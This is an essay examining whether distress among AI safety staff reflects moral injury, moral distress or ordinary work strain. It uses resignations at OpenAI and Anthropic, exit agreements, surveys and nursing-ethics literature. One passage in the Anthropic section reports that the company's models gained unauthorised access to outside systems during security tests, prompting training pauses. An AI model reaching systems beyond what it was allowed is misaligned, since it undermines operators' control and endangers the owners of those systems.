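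Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him as calling the company's conduct "in some sense" a betrayal of "the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, AI companies would test for long-term dangers, make voluntary commitments about what to do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and let legislators use those commitments as a template. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models.

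This was a shared expectation more than a promise to employees, and OpenAI could support safety laws in general while objecting to one bill. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, thought the company's objections were not made in good faith. OpenAI, when asked about the wider departures, said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about risks. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he did not regret joining the company and had probably made a positive difference there, though he wished he had left sooner. Someone who fits the model of Litz and colleagues would be more likely to condemn their whole time at the company.

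Smith and Freyd's idea of institutional betrayal may fit another part of OpenAI's conduct better. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit papers promising not to criticise the company, and threatened the equity they had already earned if they refused. This put pressure on people who depended on the company for much of their wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. If he did not know about it, Shay's definition fits awkwardly, because the leader did not knowingly betray anyone. Institutional betrayal still applies, because it covers what an institution does through its routine paperwork.

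### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, whether or not other companies did the same. It dropped this commitment in the third version of the policy, in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

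Anthropic clearly made a promise, and it gave cautious researchers a natural reason to prefer the company to its competitors. Someone who had turned down other work because of it could fairly feel misled. The company's reason for the change is also open to a strong objection. Competitors were racing in 2023 too, and the pledge arguably failed in the circumstances it was made for, because a unilateral commitment is only worth making if it holds when others do not follow.

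There is also a strong argument that the revision was defensible. The policy had always allowed amendments with the board's approval, so nobody could take it as a permanent promise. Anthropic published its reasons with the new version, and the Risk Reports and outside reviews give staff some new grounds for holding the leadership to account. If the leaders honestly concluded that pausing alone would increase the danger, they were trying to serve the purpose of the old promise by other means. Under Shay's comparison with a fiduciary, that would clear them of betrayal even if they turned out to be wrong.

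Anthropic can also still slow down without a binding commitment. In summer 2026 it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." An employee who trusts the leadership may find this enough, but the loss of the old commitment matters more to one who does not, because a binding rule is most useful to people who doubt that the leaders will choose well.

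The two best-known resignations from Anthropic in 2026 are poor evidence of how staff reacted to the change. Mrinank Sharma announced his departure earlier in the month that the new policy came out. Jacob Coxon joined the company months after the pause commitment had been dropped, so it cannot have been his reason for joining.

### The resignations of Sharma, Coxon and Robinson

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. In his letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, one of which was AI. He also said that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (CNN) and described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew).

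This is close to the language of moral injury, because it describes a gap between values and conduct. But Sharma did not say why he was leaving, and in the quoted passages he does not mention a broken promise, a leader who broke one, or anything he did that he considered wrong. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research, and that he had been neither the head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. The letter fits several explanations, including a wish for a different life, and Sharma said he planned to study poetry.

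Coxon made much more direct accusations. He trained models and was not on the safety staff, and he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood this but raced anyway because they expected any company that overtook them to be worse.

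He had relied on Anthropic's reputation rather than on any particular promise. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, he left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its work on model safety, and he found that work earnest. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. In a *WIRED* interview described in Gonzales's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026), he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

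By Coxon's account, then, Anthropic had not yet betrayed its staff. He expected competition to push it into doing so, or into disaster in some other way. Zoë Hitzig made a similar forecast when she left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, and that Hitzig expected the need for revenue to weaken those promises. Such a forecast can be a good reason to resign, but Shay's first condition requires a betrayal that has already happened.

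Anthropic's response further weakens the betrayal reading. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon thought safety might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei proposed a slower pace without halting training. paddo considers the agreement an easy way for Amodei to stay in control. paddo may be right, but the dispute is still about policy, between people who describe the danger in similar terms.

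One of Coxon's accusations does concern honesty. He wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their words for the press. If this is true, they are misleading the public but not their staff, who hear the private version. Employees who know this and help present the milder account could then have transgressed their own standards, as Litz and colleagues describe. Coxon doesn't report feeling that he did so himself.

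Of the three, David Robinson had the job most like the invented evaluator's. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). In October 2026, after three and a half years at OpenAI, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken.

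Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, repairing its safeguards after something goes wrong, and that this guarantees failures that grow as the models become more powerful. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning. He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays these passages from TechCrunch, along with OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

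A leader who promised careful testing and then knowingly released untested models would have betrayed the people who wrote the safety reports. Robinson makes a different complaint, at least in these passages. He thinks the discussion has to go beyond particular rules to a company's habits and staffing. Shay's idea of a leader's duty could cover carelessness if it were bad enough, because a fiduciary must be attentive as well as honest. But OpenAI had openly described its method as "iterative deployment" for years. An employee who comes to believe that a well-known policy is reckless has changed their mind about it, not discovered that the leaders lied.

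In a passage that Bot Mutiny relays, Robinson also wondered whether he should have stayed at OpenAI and pushed for deep changes in its staffing and culture. In the same sentence, he explained that he and his colleagues had been too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes. He expressed some doubt about his own conduct, but he also gave the kind of external explanation that, according to Litz and colleagues, protects people from shame.

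### Public letters and private shame

Few of the people who leave AI companies explain why in public. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described people "individually giving up", but said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Only a handful of those who left wrote a letter that anyone can study. Most of OpenAI's other employees seemed content at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

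The people in that handful are probably unusual in being confident enough to criticise a powerful company and well enough known for journalists to listen. Some also had the money to stop working, and 凤凰网 quotes a commenter who wanted everyone who resigned in this way to disclose how much stock they had kept or sold. That complaint hardly applies to Coxon, who left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Exit agreements may have prevented other people with worse stories from speaking publicly.

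Public letters are also written to persuade. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon urged his colleagues to use the moment to "call for different conditions". Robinson concluded that companies need stronger incentives from outside. Someone who wants to change policy has little reason to describe sleepless nights, and critics might use such details to dismiss the argument.

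The selection affects the two accounts of moral injury differently. Anger at a leader encourages people to speak, so if betrayal were widespread, public letters would probably mention it often. They mention it rarely, most plainly in Kokotajlo's remark. Shame encourages people to hide, so the employees whom Litz and colleagues would worry about most are the least likely to publish anything. Their absence from the public record is therefore no evidence either way about whether they exist, and only confidential interviews or surveys could find them.

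Posts by staff who stayed are useful because these staff did not have to justify a resignation. After Coxon's announcement, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wrote short posts of a few dozen words each. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several of them. An OpenAI employee called the current pace "frankly terrifying". An Anthropic employee assured readers that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that he believed the company was trying its best.

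In Zeteo's commentary, a journalist asked one of these employees whether she bore some personal responsibility for the situation. The process described by Litz and colleagues would begin with that question, but the employees themselves wrote mostly about fear.

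## The case that it is ordinary work strain: overwork, insecurity and fear

Fear, exhaustion, bad sleep and the wish to quit can all occur without moral injury. On the sceptical view, safety staff suffer mostly from the same strains as other ambitious young professionals: long hours, work that carries over into home life, competition for status, and jobs that may not last. Their subject is also frightening. A sceptic can accept that leaders overrule safety staff and sometimes break promises to them, and still doubt that this causes most of the suffering.

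Ordinary work strain is the simpler explanation. Someone who works 70 hours a week will be exhausted whether or not the company kept its promises. A moral explanation therefore needs evidence that safety staff suffer more than their hours and insecurity would explain, or that they suffer in a different way.

### A survey of people who work on global problems

The most relevant figures come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking. He discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez in 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact. The respondents worked on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and related causes, and most were between 25 and 45 years old. Given a list of psychological challenges, 68% reported trouble switching off after work, 60% imposter syndrome, 59% burnout, 56% guilt, and 54% anxiety or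 worry. The median respondent picked six of the challenges.

About half of the respondents (52%) said that these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Greenberg found that most were struggling, but very few seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

The ranking of complaints fits the sceptic's view. The most common complaint was about boundaries between work and the rest of life, which lawyers and junior doctors would recognise. Only 22% chose fear of death, their own or other people's, although many respondents worked on problems they thought could kill everyone. Some said their anxiety had fallen once they began working on these problems, because doing something was easier to bear than dread.

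The survey is weak evidence about safety staff. Only about 60 to 110 people answered each question, and they chose to take part, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The results also combine people working on different causes. An animal welfare campaigner and an evaluator at an AI company count equally in the 59%, and the published figures do not show how many respondents worked at AI companies.

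### The comparison with early-career academics

In 2026, people in and around AI safety argued online about whether such figures were unusual. The sceptics compared them with figures for PhD students and postdocs, who are also young, compete for status and find it hard to stop working. In a 2019 *Nature* survey of 6,320 PhD students, 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns, and 49% described a long-hours culture at their university. In a later *Nature* survey of about 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis of more than 15,000 PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% and of anxiety in 17%.

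These surveys show that high rates of distress can arise in desk jobs where nobody thinks humanity's survival depends on the work. They cannot show that the two groups are equally unhappy, because they asked different questions from Greenberg's. Naming work–life balance as a top concern, for example, is not the same as being unable to switch off.

The sceptics also pointed out that a moral explanation is flattering, so people might favour it even if it were false. "I am worn out because so much depends on me" sounds more dignified than "I work too much and worry about my next contract". Rodriguez admitted to Greenberg that part of her wanted others to admire how hard she worked, and that her guilt had something to do with feeling special, as one of a few people who might make a difference. Greenberg thought that people in such a community could end up competing over who pushed themselves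 hardest.

However, a flattering explanation can still be true, and the sceptical one is convenient for employers. A company would presumably rather hear that its staff are tired than that they think it is doing wrong. Jameton had a similar worry about hospitals.

Others objected that academia was a poor comparison because it is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs for the available posts, and little job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety feel just as bad without those pressures, something else must be troubling them, and constant exposure to the idea of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

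The sceptics replied that a well-funded field can still offer insecure jobs. By one estimate, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. People who run training programmes expected the field to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. The first figure is for staff at one time and the second is for places over a year, but together they suggest that far more people pass through the field than find a lasting post. When MATS, a fellowship programme, followed up 18 fellows five months after their extensions ended, six were doing independent research and three were unemployed.

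This reply is convincing for fellows and independent researchers, who apply for their next position every few months, much as postdocs do every few years. It is much less convincing for safety staff at AI companies, who have salaries and often equity. If job insecurity explains their distress, that insecurity must come from reorganisations and harsh performance reviews.

### Long hours at AI companies

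In 2026 the BBC interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot, some at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that lasted for weeks. A former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, and described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment. Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They’re Working 90-Hour Weeks* (2026) contrasts these accounts with the industry's predictions that AI would shorten the working week.

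The interviewees were technical staff in general, so safety staff may work different hours. But an evaluator who has to fit six weeks of testing into one week will probably have to work late. A fiercely competitive review system would also give that evaluator a reason not to argue about the deadline. Job insecurity can therefore help cause a moral problem, as well as being an alternative explanation for what looks like one.

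Some people work such hours willingly. According to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, AI researchers told the *Wall Street Journal* that the pace had worn them down and taken time away from family and friends, but repeatedly said they had chosen it. Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said there did not seem to be "any kind of natural stopping point", and explained that researchers with good ideas in a race against time do not want to leave them unexplored. A researcher can therefore be unable to switch off because of excitement and competition, without feeling guilt.

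AI tools may be making this worse. Researchers at UC Berkeley followed workers at an American technology company for eight months and found that those who used AI worked faster, took on more tasks and worked later into the day. The researchers warned that this could blur the boundary between work and free time and lead to burnout (Fortune, 2026). Staff at AI companies use such tools heavily, so they may face the same risk.

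Amin Shali, a former Google engineer, told the BBC that his sleep and health had improved since he left the company in May. He had often seen colleagues work through the night to deal with failing systems. Ordinary strain should ease like this when people work fewer hours, while moral residue or moral injury should last longer because leaving a job does not change what happened there.

Workers at Meta told the BBC that the company had "drafted" them onto AI teams, and a former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit. The same person described the work as "trying to replicate humans doing jobs". This account could be a moral objection, a complaint about a forced transfer, or both. A survey that measured only burnout would not distinguish between these.

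### Burnout among technology workers in general

If ordinary work strain is the main problem, technology workers with no connection to safety should report about as much burnout as Greenberg's respondents. They appear to. In July 2026, *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) reported that 55.7% of its respondents were at least moderately burned out, up from 44.7% a year earlier. Greenberg's 59% is only 3.3 percentage points higher. Even a random sample of 60 to 110 people would have a margin of error of roughly 9 to 12 points, and Greenberg's sample was not random.

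But the two surveys may have measured different things. Segal and Rachitsky asked people how burned out they were and counted only those who answered "moderately", "very" or "completely". Greenberg's respondents chose burnout from a list with no threshold of severity, and he noted that the word can mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. His figure might therefore include people with mild burnout, or who had recovered from it, whom Segal and Rachitsky would not have counted. Safety workers could then be less burned out than other technology workers, or more burned out if most of those who chose the item had a severe case.

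The samples also differ. The technology survey came from a newsletter about careers and product management. It had thousands of respondents in product, engineering, design, marketing and other roles, according to Lenny's Podcast's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026*. A fair comparison would ask safety staff and engineers at the same company the same question.

The technology survey is more useful for showing what burnout is associated with. The quality of a person's manager was the strongest predictor of burnout. Respondents worried more about having to do extra work for the same pay (51%) than about losing their job to AI (22%), though 41.2% were at least moderately worried about being laid off for any reason. Founders were the least burned out, and Segal and Rachitsky think this is because founders have the most control over their work.

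This last result is a problem for the moral distress view, which attributes the trouble to powerlessness. If people with little control burn out more in every kind of technology job, then a powerless evaluator might burn out without making any moral judgement. The hospital team Epstein described may also have felt better simply because they gained more say over their work.

### Stress leave at a public institute

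The AI Security Institute, a directorate of a British government department, tests the most advanced AI models. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several of its staff had taken leave or had counselling because of mental strain. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) relays that account in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*. Four people familiar with the situation pointed to the intense testing before each new release and to how quickly models were spreading and improving.

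The institute has to keep pace with the companies' announcements. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company unveiled it in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, so it could not share the work with counterparts elsewhere.

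The institute does not sell or launch models of its own. Its staff can become ill from overwork and fear without any company having wronged them, and the reported causes fit that explanation well. The case is therefore evidence that distress among people doing this work need not come from betrayal by an employer.

It counts less against moral distress. An evaluator at the institute could conclude that a company should not release a model but be unable to stop the release, because the institute has no authority over that decision. Nothing in the reported account indicates that the staff on leave felt this kind of distress, and "several" is too vague to show whether the institute has more stress leave than other government offices with tight deadlines.

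Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that people still at the company were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He also said that without a slowdown soon, there was "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term. He was describing other people's feelings, and fear is a reasonable response to believing that AI poses such a risk, whether or not they blame themselves for anything.

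Prolonged fear can itself be exhausting. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez that some of their clients live in a constant low-level state of emergency and compulsively check the news. Greenberg said that such vigilance prepares the body for drastic action and is unhealthy when it never stops. He also thought it was not new, since many people in the early 1960s had good reason to expect a nuclear war.

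### Guilt about resting and guilt about taking part

The best reply to the sceptic is that neither burnout nor fear explains guilt. Guilt is not part of burnout, and a person can be terrified of an asteroid without feeling responsible for it. In Greenberg's survey, guilt was almost as common as burnout, so a sceptic has to explain why more than half of the respondents felt that they had fallen short of some moral standard.

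Much of the guilt that survey respondents reported may have been about resting. Rodriguez cited the survey's guilt figure while describing her own feeling that she didn't deserve rest. She quoted a respondent who wrote that the world's needs are effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives." Greenberg said that guilt responds to a sense of having broken a moral standard but, like a smoke detector, can give false alarms. He asked whether morality requires anyone to work 80 hours a week.

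The evaluator from the invented case could feel guilty about doing too little or about doing wrong. After spending a Sunday hiking, the evaluator might feel guilty about the tests that nobody ran, and a productive Monday might relieve that guilt for a while. If the evaluator later feels guilty about having signed a misleading safety report, more work on the next report will not undo the wrong. The evaluator would need to correct the report, admit what happened, or at least refuse to sign another one like it.

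Guilt over doing too little fits neither moral distress nor moral injury well. The evaluator takes Sunday off to rest, and no institution prevents work that day, so the constraint in Jameton's account of moral distress is missing. Going for a hike is also hardly the kind of transgression that Litz and colleagues describe as a cause of moral injury. But the sceptic cannot call this guilt entirely ordinary, because it depends on a belief that lives are at stake in every spare hour, which an accountant who leaves work early seldom holds.

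The two can be hard to tell apart, because Litz and colleagues' definition includes failing to prevent a wrong. Suppose the evaluator skipped a test on the Friday before the hike, and the model later helped someone carry out an attack that the test would have predicted. The evaluator's guilt, which began as guilt about resting, would then be about a particular failure that harmed someone.

Some people in the field probably do feel guilty about their employer's conduct, or have friends who think they should. Rodriguez mentioned disputes over whether working on safety at a company like OpenAI reduces the danger or makes it worse. She had learned from therapists that these disagreements can damage close friendships, because one friend thinks the other may be contributing to a catastrophe. An employee who half agreed with such a friend would have good reason to feel they had done wrong.

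Greenberg's headline figure combines all these cases, since someone who felt guilty about taking a weekend off could choose the same item as someone who felt complicit in a dangerous release. The survey covered several causes, so at least some of the 56% probably worked for charities with no harmful product to feel complicit in. We don't know how many felt guilty over wrongdoing, so the figure shows that guilt, though not necessarily moral injury, is common among these people.

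### A study that could separate them

A better study would begin by asking people what they felt guilty about. Each participant could describe the most recent occasion in a few sentences, and two readers who did not know where the person worked could then sort the answers. The categories would include resting or doing too little, taking part in something wrong, and failing to stop something wrong, and an answer could fall under more than one. Researchers could also measure burnout and anxiety with established questionnaires, but the existing moral distress and moral injury scales may not suit safety staff.

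A study could test this explanation by comparing safety staff at AI companies with engineers at the same companies who work similar hours, and with evaluators at public institutes, who face similar deadlines and fears but have no commercial employer. If ordinary work strain explains the distress, all three groups should be about equally distressed once their hours, job security and fear of AI are taken into account. If broken promises or overruled objections cause much of the distress, safety staff who experienced them should be more distressed than colleagues who worked just as hard but did not.

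The researchers would also need to follow people for a year or more, through several releases. Strain from overwork should rise before a launch and fall after a holiday. Distress with a moral cause should rise after leaders overrule an objection, even in a quiet week, and fade more slowly. People who resign would be especially useful to study, because their hours change at once but they still remember the job. The study would have to keep following them after they left and protect their answers from their former employers.

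Even this design could not separate the explanations completely. Some people work long hours because they believe lives depend on it, so a comparison that adjusts for hours would remove part of the effect of their moral beliefs. A single decision can also cause both kinds of suffering. When management gives the evaluator one week to do six weeks of testing, the evaluator is overworked and, if they think the release is wrong, morally constrained as well.

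## Do uncertain employees who are free to resign count?

The narrow definition of moral distress fits an evaluator who is sure that a release is wrong and has no power to stop it. Many safety staff do not know whether a release is wrong, and they could probably find another job if they hated their part in it. A strict reader of Jameton might therefore exclude them.

### Unsure about the release, and about the job

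An evaluator who gets one week to run six weeks of tests does not know whether the model has a flaw that longer testing would have found. Even with full results, the evaluator might not know how much risk a company may impose on the public for benefits such as faster medical research. A less careful competitor might also be about to release a similar model.

The narrow definition can allow for some of this doubt. A person can be unsure whether a model is dangerous and still be certain that nobody should release it before finding out. The short deadline then keeps them from doing what they think is right. The definition is harder to apply to an evaluator who cannot decide whether one week of testing is acceptable.

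Safety staff may also doubt whether they should work at the company at all. Joe Carlsmith spent years writing about AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was "less sure than I'd like to be".

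Developers face similar doubts. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and another 43 in 2023. The developers experienced what Vaast calls moral ambivalence, the difficulty of deciding what to do when there are reasonable arguments on both sides. Ambivalence need not be distressing, and Vaast did not study safety staff in particular. But if ambivalence is a normal part of working on AI, a definition that requires certainty will exclude many employees, no matter how much they suffer.

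### Three broader definitions

The philosopher Carina Fourie argued in 2015 that Jameton's emphasis on constraint misdescribes many hospital disputes. A doctor who overrules a nurse often sincerely disagrees about what is right, rather than obstructing her arbitrarily. Fourie defines moral distress as a psychological reaction to a morally difficult situation, for example one of constraint, conflict or both. Her definition covers an evaluator who is torn between the dangers and the benefits of a release, even if management would accept either recommendation.

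Campbell, Ulrich and Grady (2016) dropped the requirement that a person be constrained. On their definition, people have moral distress if they feel bad about themselves because they see themselves as involved in something morally undesirable. They need not have done anything wrong. In one of the paper's six test cases, a psychiatrist persuades a reluctant patient to take a drug for severe depression, and two weeks later she kills herself with an overdose of it. After reviewing the case, he still thinks he acted correctly on the evidence he had, yet he feels terrible. An evaluator might feel the same after testing a model thoroughly, recommending its release in good faith, and then learning that a customer had used it in an attack. This definition is narrower than Jameton's in one respect, because the bad feelings must be about oneself. It leaves out an evaluator who feels only anger at management.

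*Reasons to Redefine Moral Distress* (Morley, Bradbury‐Jones and Ives, 2020) bases its definition on interviews with 21 critical care nurses in the UK. The definition requires a moral event, psychological distress, and a direct causal link between them. The event can be a constraint, conflict, dilemma, tension or just uncertainty. One nurse, Elizabeth, said moral distress could come from taking part in something wrong or from not knowing whether it was wrong. Continuing treatment felt to her like a "gamble on someone else's existence" because doctors often had to guess how well a patient would recover.

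Most of the nurses described a feeling that something was wrong, closer to an intuition than a firm conclusion. If bedside nurses seldom reach the certainty that Jameton's wording requires, it would be odd to demand it of people who forecast the behaviour of a new technology. Morley and colleagues also argue that denying uncertain nurses the term "moral distress" wrongs them, because they need it to make sense of their experience. This argument is less persuasive, since a different term might serve them as well.

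A critic could answer that much of what people call uncertainty is really fear. Campbell and colleagues describe a junior surgeon with too many difficult patients, who is unsure whether to keep operating or raise the problem with senior colleagues. The nursing ethicist Lucia Wocial thinks this surgeon lacks confidence more than moral knowledge, so the case doesn't require a new definition of moral distress. Morley and colleagues reply that the right course may be obvious to an onlooker but not to the surgeon. Each explanation probably fits some safety staff. A colleague could ask a hesitant evaluator whether they would still be unsure if they knew that speaking up could not hurt their next performance review.

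Broad definitions also risk including too much. *Moral distress: sometimes, there is no fix* (Brown and Solbakk, 2026) reviewed 58 papers that proposed or refined an account of moral distress. Of these, 25 emphasised institutional constraints, 19 constraints within the person, and 14 looked beyond constraints. Brown and Solbakk think the last group turned moral distress into a label for almost any distress with a moral cause. They define it instead as the anguished sense of "I must" colliding with "I can't".

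Uncertainty can produce that collision. Brown and Solbakk imagine a clinician treating a severely impaired newborn who will probably not survive. The clinician feels they must not wrong the child, but has to choose a treatment without knowing which would. An evaluator also qualifies if a deadline forces them to either sign a report or refuse, and they think either choice might be wrong, but not if they are merely puzzled. This definition suits safety staff better than the others because it includes people in real doubt without counting every worry about AI.

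### The charge that the concept assumes the sufferer is right

Jameton wrote of a nurse who "knows" the right thing to do, which implies that the nurse is right, since nobody can know something false. The nursing scholars Megan-Jane Johnstone and Alison Hutchinson argued in 2015 that the profession should abandon the concept of moral distress because it depends on the "assumed rightness" of nurses' moral judgements. In Morley's summary of the argument, nurses who assume they are right see no reason to examine their own views, so they may never learn to discuss ethics properly, and they see colleagues who disagree as obstacles. Another critic, Weinberg, adds that some cases may have no correct answer.

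The charge is more serious in AI safety than in nursing. A nurse can see that a patient is in pain, while an evaluator often has to predict harms that informed people disagree widely about. A safety team that called every overruled objection moral distress would treat disputed forecasts as knowledge, and its leaders might reasonably stop listening to its objections.

Brown and Solbakk avoid the problem by changing "knows" to "takes to be right" in the definition of moral distress. They compare the distress to fear, which is genuine whether or not the threat is real. But the change has a drawback, which they partly acknowledge. Jameton was describing a wrong that hospitals did to nurses, and a hospital wrongs a nurse by blocking her judgement only if the judgement is correct. If the judgement need not be correct, an evaluator's distress does not show that the company did anything wrong, so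 the case against a release has to rest on the test results and on arguments about acceptable risk.

Morley and colleagues think a broader definition of moral distress could improve discussion. They cite two clinicians, April and April, who were in a painful dispute over a patient's care. The two clinicians treated their distress as a sign that sincere people disagreed, and avoided casting anyone as the "moral white knight who alone knows the right choice". They believed this helped everyone agree. A safety team and a product team could try the same approach, though it would help only if the product team were also willing to change its mind.

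John Paley complained in 2004 of a different problem, that nursing had a favourite story about itself in which nurses suffer because of forces they cannot control. Critics see moral distress as part of that story. Morley defends the concept but wants nurses to reject the story and use the power they have. As evidence that they can, Morley cites interviews with 19 critical care nurses who had an average of 17 years' experience. They described a strong sense of agency in end-of-life care, and moral distress did not emerge as a theme. These nurses had identified themselves as skilled and comfortable in such work, so they may be unusual, but they show that hard decisions do not always cause moral distress.

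Paley's complaint seems even stronger when applied to distressed safety staff, because leaders read their reports, journalists want to interview them, and other employers want to hire them.

### The objection that they choose to stay

Fortune (2024) reported that experienced AI researchers and engineers have received pay packages as high as $10 million. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that people who leave the leading companies generally have strong prospects, and that those who found start-ups usually raise money easily. On this objection, employees with such options who stay have decided that the job is worth its drawbacks, and nobody has imposed that decision on them, though they may be unhappy with it.

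Nurses can resign too. *Moral Distress and Austerity* (Morley, Ives and Bradbury-Jones, 2019), which draws on the same 21 interviews, reports that 11 of the nurses had left their role or the profession, or intended to. One described new colleagues moving to private healthcare for £45,000 a year and regular office hours. Researchers have never taken such departures as proof that the nurses who stayed had no moral distress.

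Resigning also does not achieve what the distressed person often wants most. A nurse who thinks a dying patient has had enough treatment does not end the treatment by quitting, and an evaluator who thinks a model needs five more weeks of testing does not delay the launch that way. The freedom to resign does remove the constraint on refusing to take part. An employee who concludes "I should have nothing to do with this" can act on that judgement by leaving, and the company is not what stops them if they stay for the money.

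### Equity, visas and exit agreements

Some safety staff are well paid but not entirely free to resign. AI companies pay them partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, in stages, usually over several years. Anyone who resigns early loses the unvested part. Some foreign employees also depend on their employer to sponsor their visa. In the United States, holders of the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country.

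Some of these consequences of resigning are better reasons than others to call someone constrained. Having to move a family to another country is a serious obstacle. Losing unvested equity is closer to a financial cost than a constraint, at least for someone who could live comfortably without it.

OpenAI's exit agreements affected people who had already decided to leave. According to a May 2024 *Vox* report that Willison (2024) quotes, the agreements banned them for life from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

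It was only after the *Vox* report that Altman said the company had never enforced this threat, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He also wrote that the provision should never have appeared in any of the company's documents, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban and told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message. According to Carlsmith, Anthropic also used to have secret agreements of this kind, but has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

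An OpenAI employee who was thinking of leaving in April 2024 could not have known that the threat was empty. Brown and Solbakk count a constraint if the person experiences it as one, even if it later turns out to be weaker than it seemed. The agreements especially hindered anyone who thought it right to leave and then warn the public, but they are a much weaker explanation of why anyone stays now.

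Money can also weaken the first condition by making employees less certain that anything is wrong. Carlsmith named salary and equity as possible influences on his views, and planned to stay financially comfortable with the idea of leaving. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, described a similar effect without a financial motive in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that he had long played down the dangers of AI because he loved the work. An employee with a large unvested stake may therefore be unsure partly because certainty could lead them to resign and lose it. Even the employee would find it difficult to tell this kind of doubt from honest doubt.

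### The argument that a worse person would take the job

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

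The argument for staying assumes that the company will fill the vacancy, that the new person will care less about safety or be worse at it, and that this will change what the company does. The last assumption fits badly with an employee's complaint that they are powerless. If leaders always overrule an evaluator, a more compliant successor would hardly change their decisions. The evaluator could still claim to have some smaller influence, for example by designing better tests or insisting on an accurate report.

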